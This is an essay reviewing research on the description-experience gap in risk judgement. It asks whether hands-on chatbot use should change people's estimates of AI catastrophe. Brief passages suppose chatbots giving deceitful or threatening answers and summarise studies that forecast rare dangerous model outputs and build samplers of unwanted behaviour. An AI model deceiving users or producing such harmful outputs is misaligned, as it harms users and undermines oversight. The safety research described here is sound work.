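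The students who drew the balls overweighted rare outcomes less than those who read about them, but the pattern did not reverse. For a 5% chance of the larger prize, the evidence was almost evenly balanced between overweighting and underweighting. For a 5% or 10% chance of the smaller prize, students still overweighted that outcome. Aydogan and Gao also looked at the students' notes. Some had recorded every ball, others had written down the prizes without their frequencies, and some had written nothing, so students may not have retained all the information they saw on the screen.

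Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tried to separate sampling error from memory, the format of the information, and dislike of unknown odds. They gave 198 people in Nottingham decks of 40 coloured cards, with each colour standing for a sum of money. One group read the percentages, and four groups turned over cards under different conditions. For each deck, the researchers found the sure sum that a participant valued as much as drawing a card for money, and used these sums to calculate decision weights. The table gives the median weights for two outcomes, each with a probability of 0.05. The weights in the last column are one minus the published weight for winning.

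| What participants learnt from | Winning £16 | Missing out on £16 |
|---|---|---|
| Written percentages | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| All 40 cards, with a record on screen | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| The same, but unaware that these were all the cards | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| All 40 cards, without a record | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 18 cards, with the rare card drawn too often | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 18 cards, with the rare card never drawn | 0.04 | 0.00 |

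Participants who saw all the cards had no sampling error, and they still gave the rare outcomes more weight than their probability of 0.05, though less than readers did. By far the biggest change is in the last row, where people who never drew the rare card valued the deck almost as if £16 were guaranteed. In the raw choices, drawing the rare card too seldom was the only single cause with a statistically significant effect. There was some sign that having no record to consult also had an effect, mostly for rare prizes. The groups had about 40 people each, and the last two rows split one group, so a modest effect of memory could easily have gone unnoticed.

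The last row fits poorly with Hadar and Fox's account in one respect. The participants in Nottingham knew that every deck had two kinds of card, and they knew both payoffs when they chose, yet those who had never drawn the bad card almost ignored it. In Los Angeles, mentioning an unseen loss was enough to change many people's choices. The Nottingham participants may have reacted less because they saw a longer run of harmless draws (18 instead of 10), or because missing a prize is less alarming than losing points. Either way, people sometimes dismiss an event they know is possible after a long enough run without it.

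Sampling error therefore seems to explain most of the gap when people sample freely and choose once. The remaining gap is small, varies between studies, and looks more like reduced overweighting of rare events than underweighting. But neither the Rotterdam nor the Nottingham experiment included losses, so the explanation is less settled for rare harms.

In a task with repeated paid choices, Mason and colleagues' students had seen each door's results dozens of times and still chose as if the rare outcomes hardly mattered. Hadar and Fox accept that missing information can't readily explain results like these, and suggest other reasons, including boredom, tiny stakes and a belief in lucky or unlucky streaks.

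### What people say when asked for a probability

Small samples affect the probabilities people state as well as the choices they make. Cubitt and colleagues note that in Fox and Hadar's 2006 work, people's judged probabilities correlated at 0.97 with the frequencies they had experienced. Someone who has drawn seven zeros and knows nothing else about a gamble will probably estimate a low chance of a prize, and will also choose as if there were no prize. Hertwig and colleagues likewise wrote that people who had encountered an event too rarely would most likely underestimate its probability if asked.

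Ungemach and colleagues' participants saw fair samples but still chose as if rare outcomes were rarer than they were. Yet Barron and Yechiam report that people in this and similar one-choice experiments stayed well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities were close to the frequencies they had seen. Someone who reads that a loss has a 10% chance and someone who sees it in 10% of their samples can therefore both put the probability at about 10% and still choose differently.

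In Barron and Yechiam's experiment with 100 paid choices, the average estimate was well above the true rate, and 15 of the 24 participants individually both overestimated the big loss and chose as if they underweighted it. Recency pushed the two measures in opposite directions. Just after the big loss, participants were less willing to press the risky button, as the updating rule predicts, but they also said that another loss was *less* likely on the next round. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an event that has just happened is not due again for a while.

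Szollosi and colleagues proposed that participants thought they could predict the losses, which could explain why they gave high estimates but still made risky choices. Someone who thinks losses come at intervals can honestly report a high overall rate and still press the risky button whenever no loss seems due.

Memory may help to explain why estimates of rare events are often too high. When people are unsure how often something happened, their guesses drift towards the middle of the range, so their guesses for rare events drift upwards. Zhang and Dai (2023), in *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision*, found signs of this in a different kind of task. Students in Hangzhou judged how strongly two traits, such as a person's age and preferred cuisine, went together, either from a table of counts or by viewing cases one at a time. Those who viewed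 cases gave more moderate judgements, apparently because they overestimated the small counts and underestimated the large ones.

In a second experiment, the students' decisions also became more moderate, and Zhang and Dai found no support for the idea that people overestimate rare cases while underweighting them in their choices. So people's estimates and choices don't always differ in this way. However, the task had no rare disaster or prize, and the students had to work out how two traits were related before they could decide. That may have tied their decisions more closely to their estimates than a choice between two buttons does.

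People's stated probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. Nie, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*, gave 60 students gambles with small chances of winning, either in writing or through samples that matched the true odds exactly. Students who had read the odds could repeat them almost perfectly. Those who had sampled were more accurate when they answered with a frequency, such as 2 times in 10, than with a percentage. The measure of error ignored direction, so we can't tell whether their percentages were too high or too low. Anyone who asks people to turn their experience into a percentage should expect some error from the format alone.

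A gap in choices does not imply a gap in stated probabilities, for two reasons. The first is that a choice shows only whether someone's estimate is above or below a threshold. Suppose 100 people face Problem 3, mind losses in proportion to their size, and act on their estimates. They will gamble if they think the chance of losing 32 points is below about 9.4%. If all their estimates fall from 10% to 9%, all 100 switch from the sure loss to the gamble. If their estimates then fall to 1%, nobody switches, because they are all gambling already. The size of a gap in choices therefore doesn't show how much the estimates changed.

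The other reason is that people may choose without using a probability. The updating rule contains outcomes and a running value, but no estimate of how often anything happens. A person who follows it presses whichever button has the higher value. When a researcher asks for a probability, that person has to do something else, such as remember and count outcomes. Recent outcomes can dominate the running value without having the same effect on the count.

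The same could happen with estimates of AI catastrophe. Someone who uses a chatbot every day without coming to harm may trust it with more of their work, because their running estimate of its value keeps rising. If a survey then asks them for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, they may still give the 10% they gave a year earlier.

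## What happens when people have both a description and experience

Each of the students in Haifa either read the odds or sampled the outcomes, but not both. The size claim is about people who had both kinds of information, such as someone who followed the debate about AI for years and then began to use a chatbot. Experiments that combine description with experience are therefore more directly relevant to the claim than the basic gap is. They show how much experience changes the behaviour of people who already know the odds, or at least know that something bad can happen.

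### Stated odds followed by feedback

In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev describes an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2017. Participants chose 25 times between losing 1 shekel for sure and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, so both options lost 1 on average. They knew these odds from the start. From the sixth round on, they also saw the results of both options after each choice. The share who gambled rose from 49% before any feedback to 65% after five rounds of feedback.

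Erev calls this a reversal. The share who gambled rose from 49% to 65%, so the majority did change sides, but the initial split was almost even. He also compares the result with an older question of Kahneman and Tversky's, in which only 20% preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000 to a sure loss of 5. This comparison makes the effect of experience look much larger than it was, because the older question also differed in using imaginary money and a loss that was 50 times rarer.

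A change of 16 points is still surprising, because the results gave no new information to anyone who believed the stated odds. Participants also couldn't count on good and bad rounds evening out, since the researchers paid them for only one randomly selected choice. But most of them saw a short run of rounds without a large loss. The chance of this in five rounds is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Erev's explanation is that people rely on a small number of past rounds even when they know the odds.

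The same thing happens with other kinds of gamble. Hertwig and Wulff report that Erev's group examined 14 well-known oddities in how people choose from descriptions, and that most of them disappeared or reversed after a few choices with feedback. They think experience often takes precedence over description, that people sometimes ignore the description altogether, and that descriptions lose influence as they become more complicated. The written case for AI catastrophe is a long argument with many disputed steps, so it may be easier to neglect than one line about a 1-in-20 loss.

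### Warnings before and after safe experience

Cisapride, a drug for the digestive system, had about 5 million users by 1995, when the US Food and Drug Administration ordered a prominent warning on its label. After the warning, use fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among people who had taken the drug before, according to a study cited in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008). People who had taken it safely may have discounted the warning, or they may have had more reason to want the drug.

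Barron and colleagues removed that difficulty by randomly assigning when participants received a warning. Participants chose a hundred times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 10 cents, and the other paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking away $15. Before starting, one group read a warning that stated this risk. The other group read it after 50 rounds, with a note that it had been true from the start.

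By the start of the second half, both groups had read the same warning and played 50 rounds. In the clearest version of the experiment, participants saw the results of both buttons on every round, so their experience was identical too. In the second half, those who had read the warning first pressed the risky button 53% of the time, compared with 80% for those who had read it after 50 safe rounds.

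The order of the information should make no difference to someone who follows the rules of probability. Suppose a person is 90% sure that the warning is true and otherwise thinks the button is harmless. If the warning is true, the chance of 50 harmless rounds is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. If the button is harmless, the chance is 100%. By Bayes' rule, the person's confidence in the warning after 50 harmless rounds should be

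(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.895

The calculation gives the same answer whether the warning comes before or after the 50 rounds. Those rounds are weak evidence, because they lower the person's confidence by only half a percentage point.

The researchers had dropped the few participants who met the $15 loss, which could have distorted the comparison. They therefore ran another version in which any such loss appeared only at the end, and kept all 46 participants. The gap was nearly the same, at 46% against 71%. In an earlier version, where participants did not see the results of the button they hadn't chosen, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

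Habit explains part of the effect. People who had pressed the risky button many times in the first 50 rounds tended to keep pressing it. This tendency dominated their choices just after a late warning but faded quickly. Barron and colleagues estimate that habit accounts for 10% to 30% of the difference over the second half, and they attribute the rest to people giving more weight to a warning that came first.

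An early warning had no detectable advantage when people did not start making decisions until later. In a fourth version, participants only watched the results of both buttons for the first 50 rounds, and began choosing in round 51. The two groups' choices then did not differ significantly, and even those who had read the warning first took the risk 77% of the time. This version is relevant to AI because most people who read about AI catastrophe before 2022 had no decision to make about it, so their situation was more like watching than choosing. By analogy, we shouldn't assume that what they read would keep influencing them once they began to use the technology.

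In a final study, 50 people read a full description of both buttons and decided in advance how to make 100 plays. They chose the risky button for between 24% and 28% of the plays. People who had also pressed the buttons chose it far more often, 53% and 80% of the time, but the comparison isn't exact because planning a hundred plays at once differs from making them one by one. Barron and colleagues' preliminary conclusion is that people give more weight to gains they have experienced than to gains they have read about.

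Outside the laboratory, people may not read a warning about something they already use. In *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, Conzola describes a "familiarity effect" that researchers have found with many products. The more familiar people are with a product, the less likely they are to notice, read, remember or obey its warnings. He adds that feeling familiar with a product is only loosely related to how much someone has used it, so advertising might have a similar effect.

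### When a description keeps its influence

Experience doesn't always outweigh description. In *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences*, Kopsacheilis (2017) gave 118 people in Nottingham decks of cards in two colours. Some read the percentages of each colour, and the others drew as many cards as they liked. The participants learnt how much money each colour was worth only after sampling but always before choosing, so nobody could take a gamble without knowing that it had a bad outcome.

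Knowing this seems to have made a large difference. In Haifa, 88% of the students who sampled preferred an 80% chance of 4 to a sure 3. When Kopsacheilis offered an 80% chance of £4 against a sure £3.20, only about 30% of samplers took the gamble, compared with 26% of those who had read the percentages. The gap between samplers and readers was therefore about 5 percentage points, down from 52 in Haifa. The two experiments are not perfectly comparable, because Kopsacheilis offered a slightly better sure amount and much higher stakes.

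The decision weights are consistent with this. Readers gave a 5% chance of missing out on £16 an average weight of 0.40, and samplers gave it 0.31, so both groups overweighted it, but samplers did so less. The difference between the groups is uncertain, because one statistical test found that samplers' weights followed the true probabilities more closely, while another found no significant difference.

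The participants in this experiment had unusually good samples. They made a median of 30 draws, and in about 90% of cases they saw both colours. When Kopsacheilis looked only at people who had drawn the rare colour too seldom and had no record of their draws to consult, the original pattern returned, and they were more willing to gamble when the rare outcome was bad. As in Cubitt and colleagues' experiment, people more easily neglected a bad outcome they knew about when they had seldom or never encountered it. People likewise have little or no experience of AI catastrophe. However, the experiment involved only gains, and the bad outcome was just missing out on £16.

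### What happened to me and what happened to others

In all of these experiments, the description and the experience differed in form as well as source, because the warnings were sentences and the results were numbers on a button. In *The tree of experience in the forest of information*, Simonsohn, Karlsson and colleagues (2008) kept the form the same and changed only whether the information came from a person's own dealings or someone else's.

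They ran one experiment with 72 students in Gothenburg, in sessions of 12. In each round, the computer divided the 12 into groups of four, and everyone chose a number from 1 to 7. If a whole group chose 7, each member earned 130 Swedish crowns, about $16. But a player who chose 7 when someone else in the group chose 1 earned only 10 crowns, while choosing 1 guaranteed 70. Players earned the most by matching the lowest number that anyone else in their group chose, but they had to guess what it would be. After each round, all 12 students saw everyone's choices, and then the computer formed new groups at random.

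Because students were regrouped at random, other groups' choices were as good a guide to the next round as their own group's. Yet students responded about twice as strongly to the choices of the people they had just played with. Those choices could lead them to raise or lower their numbers, so the extra weight did not in itself make them more or less cautious.

In two further experiments, pairs played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Only their own partner's behaviour had a statistically significant influence on what players did next. Players knew what had happened in the other pairs' games but gave it less weight. When the researchers asked how many people in those games had betrayed their partners, the answers were highly accurate. In the last experiment, players wrote down everyone's choices after each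 round and still responded only to their own partner's.

This is the best evidence that experience counts for more simply because it is one's own. But it concerns choices in a game, and the students observed other people's actual behaviour, which is much closer to experience than reading a book is.

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel looked for a similar effect over whole lifetimes in *Depression Babies* (2009). Anyone can look up how the stock market has performed over the past century, but each generation has lived through only part of it. Malmendier and Nagel compared American households of different ages, controlling for age, survey year and other household characteristics. Their results are about the returns that people of any generation have lived through, not just survivors of the Great Depression. Young households held few stocks in the early 1980s, after a decade of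 poor returns, and many in the late 1990s, after a boom. Recent returns had the strongest effect, but returns early in life still mattered decades later.

The published version of *Depression Babies*, which uses surveys from 1960 to 2007, reports that people who had lived through low returns took fewer financial risks, and adds that they were also more pessimistic about future returns. But these people were not randomly assigned to a generation, and those who lived through a slump also read about it every day. Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, found that people raised in West Germany were more likely to own stocks if they had lived through stronger economic growth. They did not find this pattern among people raised in communist East Germany, so the effect may depend on the economic system in which a person grew up.

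The German COVID-19 panel comes closest to measuring a catastrophe estimate, because it asked people directly about a risk. In *How personal experiences shaped risk judgments during COVID-19*, Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Wagner and Hertwig (2024) analysed answers from 15,015 people in 17 rounds between March 2020 and April 2022. Participants rated the risk that they or their family would catch the virus in future, from 0 (very small) to 10 (very large). The average rating was 5.3 among people who had already been infected, 5.1 if only a family member had been, 4.6 if it was a friend, colleague or neighbour, and 3.8 among people who knew nobody who had been infected. The difference between the first and last groups is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which psychologists consider medium-sized.

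People gave higher ratings the closer the infection had come to them. But those who caught the virus may already have been more exposed to it. A nurse with two children at school is more likely to have been infected than a retired person living alone, and can reasonably expect to be infected again. The groups also differed in how much they feared climate change and political extremism, which having had COVID-19 is unlikely to explain. So some of the difference in their ratings probably comes from how they already differed before anyone was infected.

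Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues also compared experience with media coverage. Ratings were higher when newspapers mentioned the virus more often, but this association was weaker than the one with infection. This comparison is a poor test of description against experience because the researchers counted mentions in the national press, not what each participant read. Coverage was heaviest at the start of the pandemic, when few Germans had been infected, and lightest when cases peaked.

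Experience doesn't always have even this much influence. Simonsohn and colleagues summarise older research in which people who had lived through a natural disaster prepared better for the next one, but people who had been in car accidents were no more likely to wear seat belts. The effect can also wear off. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers drove more carefully after a severe collision, but had partly returned to risky driving by the third month.

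Experience doesn't always raise people's estimates, either. Barron and colleagues cite a survey in which people who had drunk alcohol gave a lower estimate of the risk of a car accident than people who had never drunk. Most of the drinkers had presumably come to no harm. As with the infections, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the experience and how much came from people with lower estimates being more likely to drink in the first place.

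### Why descriptions of global warming failed to alarm

Weber's 2006 article on climate change is the closest precedent for the conjecture about AI. Scientists had been describing a large danger for years, but the public and governments were much less worried than the scientists. Weber wanted to explain why the descriptions had so little effect.

Weber relied on a theory that people process risks in two ways. One is fast and automatic, and works by association to produce a feeling such as fear or dread. The other is slow and deliberate, and uses learned rules, such as those of probability. When the two disagree, she argued, people usually follow the feeling. A person with a phobia knows that the fear is unreasonable but still feels it. Global warming was the opposite case, since people could understand the reasoning and accept that the danger was serious without feeling alarmed.

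She thought descriptions of global warming failed to produce that feeling because they were abstract, often statistical, and about the distant future. People imagine a hurricane due tomorrow in concrete detail, but they think of coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years only in general terms, which stir little emotion. The costs of acting, however, are immediate and easy to picture. Arguments about AI catastrophe had similar problems before 2022, because they were about machines that didn't exist yet and harms nobody could picture precisely.

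But Weber's account allows that words can also have a strong effect. She cites evidence that reports about "mad cow disease" frighten people more than reports that call the same disease bovine spongiform encephalitis. Her proposed remedy, simulating what warming would do to people's home regions or places they love, was also a kind of description. On this view, fear depends on how concrete and close the danger seems, and a good story might convey that as well as an afternoon spent using a chatbot.

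Later surveys cited by Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues give some support to Weber's claim about personal experience. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) found that direct experience affected beliefs about environmental risks more strongly and consistently than other people's experience did. In a 2015 survey of 24 countries by Broomell, Budescu and Por, people with personal experience of global warming were more likely to endorse specific measures against it.

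These associations could run in either direction. People experience a hot summer or a flood, not global warming itself, and have to decide whether it is part of a trend. Hertwig and Wulff note that a gradual rise in temperature is hard to detect among random changes in the weather. Someone who already believes in the trend is more likely to count a hot summer as an experience of it, so belief could produce the reported experience instead of the reverse. If users interpret a chatbot's abilities in the light of what they have read about AI, studies of chatbot use will face the same problem.

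### How far the size claim holds

The size claim is well supported for small, repeated choices with quick feedback, though Kopsacheilis's results show that a description can keep most of its influence when people have seen enough of the bad outcome. The support is weaker for stated estimates. It comes mainly from surveys, in which people's experience is hard to separate from their circumstances and earlier beliefs. The surveys also compare group averages rather than tracking how each person's estimate changes.

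Some experiments present the same information about a realistic risk either as a description or through experience. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues describe one in which adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines either read about the benefits and harms or saw them one case at a time in an interactive simulation. The simulation group was more likely to become willing to be vaccinated. In another experiment, people who sampled the possible returns of a risky fund invested more in it than people who read a description, and estimated the probability of a loss more accurately. These results favour the size claim, but the experiments compared a simulation with a single text.

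No experiment of this kind can reproduce years of reading. A person who has read about AI since 2015 may have raised their estimate of the risk from 1% to 10% so gradually that they never noticed, and then from 10% to 15% in one memorable week with a chatbot. They would probably say that the chatbot changed their mind, although reading had moved their estimate nearly twice as far.

The strongest results also depend on people having experienced outcomes of the risk in question, which chatbot users may not have done. Erev's participants saw whether the large loss occurred, and the Germans either caught the virus or didn't. Using a chatbot gives people experience of AI, but it is much less clear that it gives them experience of the risk of an AI catastrophe.

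## What a conversation with a chatbot does and does not sample

Each click in the Haifa experiment gave a student evidence about the odds, whether or not it produced points. But when someone asks a chatbot to plan a holiday, neither the quality of the plan nor the fact that nothing terrible happened while the chatbot wrote it settles whether advanced AI will one day cause a catastrophe.

| | Sampling task | Chatbot sessions |
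|---|---|---|
| What one trial reveals | A payoff, sometimes the rare one | An answer, but neither a catastrophe nor its absence |
| How the trials are related | Each draw is independent | Sessions with one model are much alike |
| What lies behind them | Odds that never change | Models that developers keep replacing |
| What a description offers | Exact odds from someone who controls them | Arguments and estimates that experts dispute |
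| Who can meet the rare outcome | Anyone who draws often enough | No survivor, if the outcome is extinction |

A chatbot user also has more influence over the responses they get than the student did. A button in Haifa paid out the same way no matter who pressed it, but a chatbot's answer depends on the question. Someone who asks only for recipes and someone who asks for help with a research problem can use the same model for a year and learn quite different things about it.

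The experimenters knew the true odds, so they could compare a student's choices with what those odds warranted. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so we can't say whether an estimate of 1% is too low or one of 40% is too high. This means we can't measure the kind of gap found in the laboratory, only whether people's estimates change and in which direction.

### All-clear days on Vesuvius

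Nearly 800,000 people live in the "red zone" around Mount Vesuvius, near Naples. They have stayed despite volcanologists' warnings and the offer of a cash payment for moving away. Hertwig and Wulff attribute their calm to an "all-clear experience". The volcano last erupted in March 1944, so most residents have never lived through an eruption.

To illustrate how reassuring this can be, they use the rule of succession, which comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The rule starts by treating every possible daily chance of an eruption, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After *n* days without an eruption, the probability that the next day will also pass without one is

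(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Twenty years is about 7,300 days, so someone who has lived there that long gets a probability of 7,301/7,302, which Hertwig and Wulff give as .999. On this evidence, the resident can be almost certain about tomorrow.

Under the same assumptions, the probability that the next *m* days will all be clear is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1). For another 7,300 days, that is 7,301/14,601, or about 50%. The resident who is almost certain that nothing will happen tomorrow should therefore consider an eruption within 20 years about as likely as not. Hertwig and Wulff call a similar trap the "primacy halo". A risk that is tiny on any one occasion can become large over a lifetime, but people meet the safe occasions first and judge by those.

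The 50% comes largely from the starting assumption, which ignores everything geologists know, so it is not a serious forecast for Vesuvius. Hertwig and Wulff call this way of modelling experience simplistic. But the model shows that a person can be right to feel safe today and still face a large risk.

Chatbot users have even less evidence than the residents. Vesuvius could have erupted on any of those 7,300 days, so each quiet day sampled the risk of an eruption. A chatbot from 2023 may have been too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever anyone typed. If so, a harmless session with it did not sample the risk of catastrophe, and it reveals nothing about how a more powerful system would behave.

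Volcanologists can also study earlier eruptions, including the one that buried Pompeii. Nobody can look back on human extinction, though, so whether the risk last year was one in a million or one in five, everyone who checks today will find that humanity survived. Catastrophe estimates usually also cover disasters that would kill only part of humanity, and survivors could learn from those. But AI has not caused one, so nobody has sampled either kind of disaster yet.

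### Five hundred conversations with the same model

How much a long run of harmless sessions should reassure someone depends heavily on how they count the sessions. For example, an invented user starts with a catastrophe estimate of 10%. She thinks that if a catastrophe is coming, today's chatbots will give some sign of it, such as a deceitful or threatening answer, in 1% of sessions. If no catastrophe is coming, she expects no such signs. A harmless session is therefore 99% likely in the first case and certain in the second. She has had 500 sessions, all harmless.

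Suppose she treats the sessions as independent, like draws from a button. The chance of 500 harmless sessions if a catastrophe is coming is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate is

(0.1 × 0.0066) / (0.1 × 0.0066 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.0007

Her estimate has fallen from 10% to about 0.07%, and she has almost stopped believing in the danger.

Now suppose she treats all 500 sessions as a single piece of evidence, because they all came from one model. The calculation becomes

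(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.099

Her estimate is now 9.9%. Her experience and starting belief are the same in both calculations, but the results differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

The second answer is much closer to what her evidence supports. Every session draws on the same trained network, which its developer has tried to train not to give alarming answers. Once she has seen it behave well fifty times, she can predict the next fifty, so she learns very little from them. If she had used five quite different models and counted each once, her estimate would be about 9.6%. Real sessions with one model cover different subjects and aren't exact copies of one another, so together they probably count as more than one observation, but nobody knows how many more.

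The 1% is also a guess. The predecessors of a dangerous system might be just as polite as those of a safe one. Harmless sessions would then be equally likely in both cases, and her estimate should stay at 10%. Harmless sessions should raise it only if they are more likely when a catastrophe is coming than when it isn't, which is hard to believe of most conversations.

Models do misbehave, but often too rarely for one person to notice. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the problem that developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day. If query *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output in *n* queries is

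1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

The earlier calculation about doctors and seizures applies here, except that the probability can differ from one query to the next. Suppose a bad output occurs on average once in 10 million queries. A person who sends 5,000 queries has about a 0.05% chance of seeing it. A service that answers a billion queries a day will produce it about 100 times daily.

Jones and colleagues found that a few queries often account for much of the risk, so a user who never types anything like them is even less likely to see the behaviour than the average suggests. The researchers therefore estimated how likely each query was to produce a bad output, even when the output they got was harmless. They then used the ten riskiest queries in a small set to predict the risk of the riskiest query in a much larger one. In forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information,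 they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value.

An ordinary user can't do this, because one answer doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one. Even specialists find such behaviour hard to collect. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for building samplers that produce a rare unwanted behaviour on demand. None of the earlier training methods it tested did better than a simple baseline of generating responses from the original model, keeping those that show the behaviour, and training on them. That baseline can still only collect examples at the rate the original model produces them.

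### The odds behind the button keep changing

AI users can't rely on the model staying the same, whereas a student who had worked out what a button paid in the first ten clicks could rely on it for the next ten. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks each system's "50% time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the system is predicted to complete half the time. METR (2026) put the horizon of the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, with a range of 1.6 to 6.9.

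In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is more than 270 times as long as GPT-4's, and METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. By November, METR researchers were reporting the same difficulty in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the new results show OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completing tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year.

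These figures probably exaggerate the change that people see in their own work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear goals that a computer can score. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons on messy real work. He adds that OpenAI's horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Faisal also reports that the models still do worse than people on work that requires judgement.

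Even on Naam's figures, the models improved. If the danger depends on how capable a system is, harmless sessions with a weak model are draws from a safer gamble than the one people will face later. A casual user might not notice that the gamble has changed. A model with a horizon of a few minutes and one with a horizon of several hours may give equally good advice about a leaking tap, and only someone who gives them a long task will see how much they differ.

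Smoking is a more familiar risk of this type. Hertwig and Wulff point out that nearly all smokers have the same reassuring experience at first, because lung cancer takes decades to appear. The risk of dying from it then rises much more steeply for smokers than for people who have never smoked. They cite the suggestion that these early years explain why young smokers see little or no risk in each cigarette. Young smokers can see what has happened to older smokers, but there is no older generation of AI users whose experience could warn current ones.

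### Arguments without agreed odds

Descriptions of AI risk also differ from the ones in the laboratory. When students read that a gamble had a 10% chance of losing 32 points, the number came from the people who had programmed the gamble. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade. Nobody can check his figure against a known set of outcomes, so readers have to decide how far they trust him, and two people may come away from the same sentence with very different estimates.

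A description can raise an estimate even when it contains no odds. Hertwig and Wulff cite work showing that people judge a danger more probable when a warning lists the specific forms it could take. In another study, people who had imagined committing an armed robbery and getting arrested thought those events more likely. Confidence in a claim also tends to grow with repetition, whether the claim is true or false. So years of reading about AI catastrophe could raise people's estimates even if the arguments were poor, and this effect is separate from how people weight stated odds.

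The last of Hertwig and Wulff's four states of knowledge, with neither description nor experience, matters here. It arises when there is no valid way to classify the cases and no evidence from which to derive numbers. They write that research on the gap is "mute" about this state. Hertwig had earlier called it the "void of ignorance" in *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience* (2012).

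AI catastrophe seems to belong there, despite the many books and papers about it. They describe how a catastrophe might happen, but they can't give odds as a leaflet about vaccine side effects can. Hertwig and Wulff do count a bare warning about second-hand smoke as a description, but researchers know from records how often second-hand smoke kills, even if the warning omits the number. There are no such records for AI catastrophe. The research therefore can't show how much hands-on use should change a catastrophe estimate, and any prediction from it relies on analogy.

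According to Hertwig and Wulff, people in this state also rely on analogy. When Covid-19 appeared, they had to ask whether the new virus was more like a common cold or more like Middle East respiratory syndrome. Analogy matters for chatbots too, because someone who thinks of a chatbot as another piece of office software will conclude from 500 useful sessions that the product works, while someone who thinks of it as an early version of a machine more capable than its makers will see in them how quickly that machine is arriving.

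### An estimate with two parts

The second person's reasoning is easier to follow if we split the estimate into two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe given powerful AI)

This assumes that only a powerful AI could cause the catastrophe. Both factors also have to refer to the same period, such as the next 30 years. Bengio's product of four probabilities works on the same principle.

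Suppose a man thinks there is a 30% chance that powerful AI will be developed and a 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it were. His estimate of the risk of catastrophe from powerful AI is therefore 3%. He then spends a week with a chatbot that does things he had thought were decades away, and he raises the first probability to 60%. He has learnt nothing about whether people could control such a system, so he leaves the second at 10%. His estimate of the risk is now 6%.

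These numbers are invented too, but they show how experience can double someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe without any bias. The man has corrected a forecast about technology, and his higher estimate follows from that by multiplication. He hasn't given a rare event too much weight or been frightened by one vivid experience. A well-written technical report could have had the same effect if he had read and believed it.

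However much the chatbot impresses him, the first factor can't exceed 1, so his estimate can't exceed 10%. If he had begun with 0.9 for powerful AI, his estimate would have started at 9% and could have risen by only one point. Among people who found the chatbot impressive, those who had dismissed powerful AI should therefore raise their estimates more than those who had long expected it. If the chatbot disappointed the man and he lowered the first factor to 0.15, his estimate would fall to 1.5%.

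The second factor could also change. If he concludes from the chatbot's politeness that a powerful AI would probably be easy to control, he might lower that factor to 0.04 while raising the first to 0.6. His estimate would then be 2.4%, lower than when he started, even though he would now think powerful AI is twice as likely.

### Three rival predictions

Three predictions about hands-on use follow from this comparison, and they disagree about more than whether concern goes up or down.

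| Prediction | Estimate soon after use | Estimate months later | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless use reassures people | Lower | Lower still | Powerful AI seems less dangerous |
| A surprising ability alarms people | Higher | Close to where it began | The danger feels closer for a while |
| Use changes forecasts of capability | Higher if the AI impresses, lower if it disappoints | The same, until better or worse systems appear | Powerful AI seems more or less likely |

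The prediction that harmless use reassures people has the most laboratory research behind it, and Weber made a similar one about climate change. In extreme cases, people who learn from experience neglect the rare event completely, which de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Beware of black swans*, call the "Black Swan effect". Hertwig and Wulff apply the same reasoning to accidents at work, where people are warned of a danger but experience long runs of safe days. They expect the warnings to lose more of their effect if ignoring them makes the job faster and more comfortable, and many people use chatbots for that same speed and comfort.

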